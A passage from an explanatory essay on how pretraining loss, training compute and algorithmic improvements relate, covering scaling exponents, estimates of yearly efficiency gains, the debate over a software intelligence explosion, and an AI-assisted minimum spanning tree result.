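| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
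| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models gained more than ten points with no visible change in loss. Among the 2026 models, only the August internal model breaks the pattern of lower loss going with a higher score, but the gains were not proportional to the falls in loss. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to the November model, loss fell six times as much and the score rose by 6.9 points. Newer models also tend to have better reinforcement learning, so loss and score may agree partly because everything improved over the same months. Mowshowitz raises this doubt about the link between OpenAI's loss and its results in mathematics.

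Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height. OpenAI's main test set is its internal code, which suits coding models but is a poor measure of GPT-2 or GPT-3. Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible by running its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set, with the same tokens and OpenAI's permission. It reported 0.819, close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

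Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit on development, but two of his objections also apply to compute estimates. Reinforcement learning raises ability without lowering the loss, and developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A limit would also encourage companies to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which would further weaken the link between loss and ability.

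Pachocki thinks pretraining creates the abilities and later training draws them out. That may be true, and it would explain why GPT-4's loss was low enough to support the reasoning models that followed. But it means that models with the same loss can differ in ability, depending on what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's o1, for example, has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher.

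More pretraining compute doesn't guarantee a lead either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect Grok 4 lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

The losses of OpenAI's models show how misleading it can be to extrapolate from an old curve. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4.5 at about ten times the pretraining compute of its predecessors, and GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. If every further factor of ten had lowered the loss by the same amount, reaching the 0.761 that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved in 2026 would have taken around 5 × 10^29 FLOP, or about 40 years on a million H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed. The calculation is rough, partly because OpenAI changed how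 it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, but a scaling law that flattens towards a floor would give an even larger total.

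## How better algorithms change the estimate

A projection from measured runs holds only for the algorithm used in those runs. The curve through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 was so far off partly because OpenAI changed how it trained later models. If a problem of size n takes c × n^b operations, a better algorithm can lower the constant factor c, the growth exponent b, or both. Lowering c reduces the compute by the same factor at every problem size, while lowering b reduces it by a larger factor as n grows.

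Suppose a program takes 10n² nanoseconds for an input of size n. One programmer halves the constant factor, and another finds a method that takes 300n^1.5 nanoseconds.

| Problem size | Original program | Half the constant | Smaller exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 9.5 milliseconds |
| 1 million | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours | 5 minutes |
| 1 billion | 317 years | 159 years | 110 days |

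The second programmer's method takes only 5 percent less time than the original in sample runs of size 1,000, but it is about a thousand times faster at a size of one billion.

The same two kinds of improvement exist in neural networks. If a model's loss exceeds the floor by A × C^−α, where C is training compute, a better method can lower A or raise α. In small experiments α is about 0.09, and at that value lowering A by 10 percent cuts the compute needed to reach any loss to about a third. Raising α saves more compute at lower target losses.

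### How fast the compute for a fixed performance falls

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given performance falls each year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this compute had fallen about threefold a year for language models between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other similar estimates, including a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

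Studies of newer models tend to find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, draws a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho collects these results and one by Parker Whitfill and two co-authors.

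| Study | Yearly fall in compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide because few developers publish their training compute, and a trend line fitted to a handful of models can have almost any slope. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 240 million. Ho's 2024 model is more elaborate, but it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Ho calls the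 objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Some measured reductions in training compute also leave out compute that the method requires. DistilBERT, a small model trained to copy a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities and used 3 percent as much training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could copy it.

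Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Suppose a general system would take 10^30 FLOP to train with today's methods. If the rate held, reducing that to 10^26 FLOP would take 13 years at twofold a year, four at tenfold and a little over two at fiftyfold. An estimate of training compute therefore needs to state which year's methods it assumes. Cotra's forecast went wrong largely because she set the rate of algorithmic improvement too low.

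### Taking the improvements apart

A threefold or tenfold yearly gain suggests a steady supply of new ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for those ideas in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They reversed a small transformer's modern features one at a time, such as the way it records word order or keeps its internal numbers in range, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

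Most features cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 given by multiplying the separate savings, because some improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

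The team then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grew. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory instead of using attention. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, all tiny by current standards. With the floor set at a loss of 1.9, the fitted values of α were:

- modern transformer: 0.093
- transformer with its newer features removed: 0.089
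- LSTM: 0.067

The newer features mostly lowered the constant, while the transformer itself changed the exponent. The next table shows how many times as much compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer. The last two rows are extrapolations.

| Point of comparison | LSTM compute relative to transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss 3.4 above the floor | 7.9 times |
| Loss 2.5 above the floor | 29 times |
| Training budgets of 2017 | 77 times |
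| Training budgets of 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) | about 1,300 times |

The last figure combines a factor of 352 from the transformer with a factor of 3.7 from switching from Kaplan's way of dividing the compute budget to Hoffmann's. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two large changes account for 88 percent of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Moore's law over ten years.

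The 3,360 figure depends on extrapolating far beyond the measured runs. By the six-FLOP rule, the largest transformer run took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation factor is around 65,000. The statistical error in the exponents is tiny, at most 0.001. But if the gap between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves still agreeing at 10^16 FLOP, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. An LSTM with better settings might well narrow the gap, since hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster with scale, which makes the direction of the result believable, but the size of the gain at 2023 budgets is much less certain.

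### Why small runs misjudge an improvement

The change from Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's is the clearest case, because the formula for the loss gives the saving at any budget. With the 2022 constants, as Gundlach and colleagues use them, Hoffmann's split saves a factor of 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP and only 1.07 at 10^18. A researcher comparing the two on runs of those sizes would conclude that the advantage was disappearing. At 10^22 FLOP it is back to 3.4, and at 10^24 it is about 18. (The 2024 re-fit penalises Kaplan's split less, but the saving still grows at large budgets.)

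Small runs can also make a method look better than it would in a large run. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, says that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Dividing a projected total by the saving seen in small runs can therefore give an answer that is too high or too low. It is safer to run the new method at several sizes and fit a new curve, although a slight error in the exponent still becomes a large error when the curve is extrapolated far beyond those runs.

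When an algorithm's savings depend on scale, the measured yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because training budgets keep growing. Compared with ordinary transformers, they stay twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. The design never changes, so a forecaster who treats the 63 percent as the rate of invention would mistake the effect of larger budgets for new ideas.

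### The dispute over scale-dependent gains

Researchers disagree about what this means for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, and so become better at improving it, while the hardware stays the same. This feedback loop could quickly reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability. But if the largest gains appear only in large training runs, a fixed stock of chips might limit the loop.

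In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) thinks the limit is serious. His team tested improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale gave a combined saving of 3.5 times, though one of them, FlashAttention, speeds up training without reducing the number of operations. He puts the savings from advances that need large amounts of compute, chiefly the transformer, at 10 to 50 times or more, and attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain to them. He classified the improvements mostly from published work, because his team didn't test them at several model sizes.

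Ho accepts scale dependence as part of the explanation but doubts it is the whole explanation. In the year before he wrote, models improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains that more easily. Developers now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. If data is the main source of progress, the shortage of chips may matter less.

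The argument then depends on r, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the usual models, an explosion happens if r is above about 1. Ho sees two errors in the published estimates of r. They are based on efficiency improving threefold a year when tenfold is more likely, which makes r too low. They also attribute to research gains that came from larger training runs, which makes r too high. On balance, he now considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the second error with an extreme model, in which better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the available training compute.

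In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson (2026) agrees that scale dependence inflates r but thinks the effect is small. He assumes that AI companies compare the compute used to train each new model with the compute the previous year's methods would have needed to match it. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should test the 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold, which lowers r by about a quarter in this example.

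The fitted exponents allow a rough check of Davidson's guess. Even if each year's methods were as scale-dependent as the transformer was compared with the LSTM, tripling the compute would inflate the yearly gain by a factor of only about 1.5. That would lower r by about a third in his example, which is more than he supposes but not enough to prevent an explosion. His argument doesn't support the estimates Ho had in mind, which are based on a decade of data during which training budgets grew enormously. The companies' own figures could settle much of this, and Davidson asks them to publish the comparison at constant compute.

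Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Both could be right, since the chips a company already owns may be enough to test many ideas at that size.

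The training run for a general system is much larger than any measured run, so a method with a better scaling exponent may save far more compute there than in any test.

### How fast ordinary algorithms improve

Outside neural networks, records of algorithmic improvement go back to the 1940s. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each made up of exact algorithms for one problem. The paper counts an algorithm as an improvement only if it has a better worst-case bound.

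| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Over 20 years, an algorithm improving at the median rate becomes about three times as fast for a problem of size 1,000 and 140 times as fast for one of size a billion. But few algorithm families improve at close to that rate. Almost half barely improved, in some cases because the first algorithm was already the best possible. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, mostly because a polynomial method replaced an exponential one.

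Improvements also come in jumps, and each family of algorithms averages only 1.44 of them after its first algorithm. In 1971, Knuth reduced the time for building an optimal search tree from exponential to cubic, and two other researchers reduced it to n log n the same year. Nobody has found a better exact method since. A yearly average is therefore of little use for predicting the progress of a single algorithm, which most likely won't improve in any given year.

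These rates ignore constant factors, which would be a serious flaw if better bounds usually came with larger constants. Sherry and Thompson counted the steps in the published descriptions of the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families, and found that including the constants left the gains nearly the same. They admit the remaining families may be worse, because complicated algorithms are harder to count and tend to have larger constants.

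A method for maximum flow, the problem of sending as much as possible through a network of limited capacity, is one of the exceptions. Its running time is almost proportional to the size of the network, which one researcher called "absurdly fast". But according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Achieve ‘Absurdly Fast’ Algorithm for Network Flow* (2022), it gave an advantage only on networks far larger than real ones. The new 3-SAT algorithms have the same drawback, but much worse.

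### A better bound found by AI

A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using the set of links with the lowest total weight, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins a group of towns. Otakar Borůvka published the first method for finding one in 1926. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm (one that makes no random choices) that runs in time proportional to the number of links. Any algorithm has to look at every link, so none can be faster by more than a constant factor.

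In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) relays a statement by three researchers that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced the main ideas behind a result with minimal human help. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result, which settles a question that had been open for decades.

The new minimum spanning tree algorithm is unlikely to be faster in practice. The previous deterministic record, set by Bernard Chazelle in 2000, was a running time proportional to m × α(m, n), where m is the number of connections, n is the number of points, and α is a function that grows very slowly. Cristian points out in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that α is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. Ignoring constant factors, the new algorithm can therefore be at most four times faster than Chazelle's, and the extra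 work of a more complicated method could easily cancel that gain.

An algorithm from 1995 that makes random choices already ran in linear time on average, meaning time proportional to m, the number of links. The University of Washington lecture notes *Minimum Spanning Tree* call it "probably not practical, but very interesting". Programmers often use Joseph Kruskal's method from 1956, which mainly sorts the links by weight. For a billion links, sorting adds a factor of about 30, so a linear method would be faster only if its constant factor were less than about 30 times Kruskal's.

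In *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm*, Pettie and Ramachandran (1999) described a deterministic method and proved that no other could beat it by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't determine its running time. Assuming that the new algorithm relies only on comparing edge weights, as the open question required, their method must also run in linear time, and programmers have had a linear-time algorithm for 27 years without knowing it. The AI contributed a new theorem about the problem but probably did not change the compute needed to solve it in practice.

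### AI's effect on the pace of research

AI also affects how quickly people find improvements of every kind, including the small ones that lower a constant. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports one sign of this in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 2 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8 percent a year later. This measures programmers' output, though, and a fourfold increase in such code needn't make research four times as fast.

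In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

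METR's figure measures what models can do, which depends on growing compute as well as better methods, so it doesn't establish that software progress alone has doubled its pace. If software progress had doubled its pace, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the fall from 10^30 to 10^26 FLOP would take about four years instead of eight. The figure is also weak evidence about messier work where success is hard to define.
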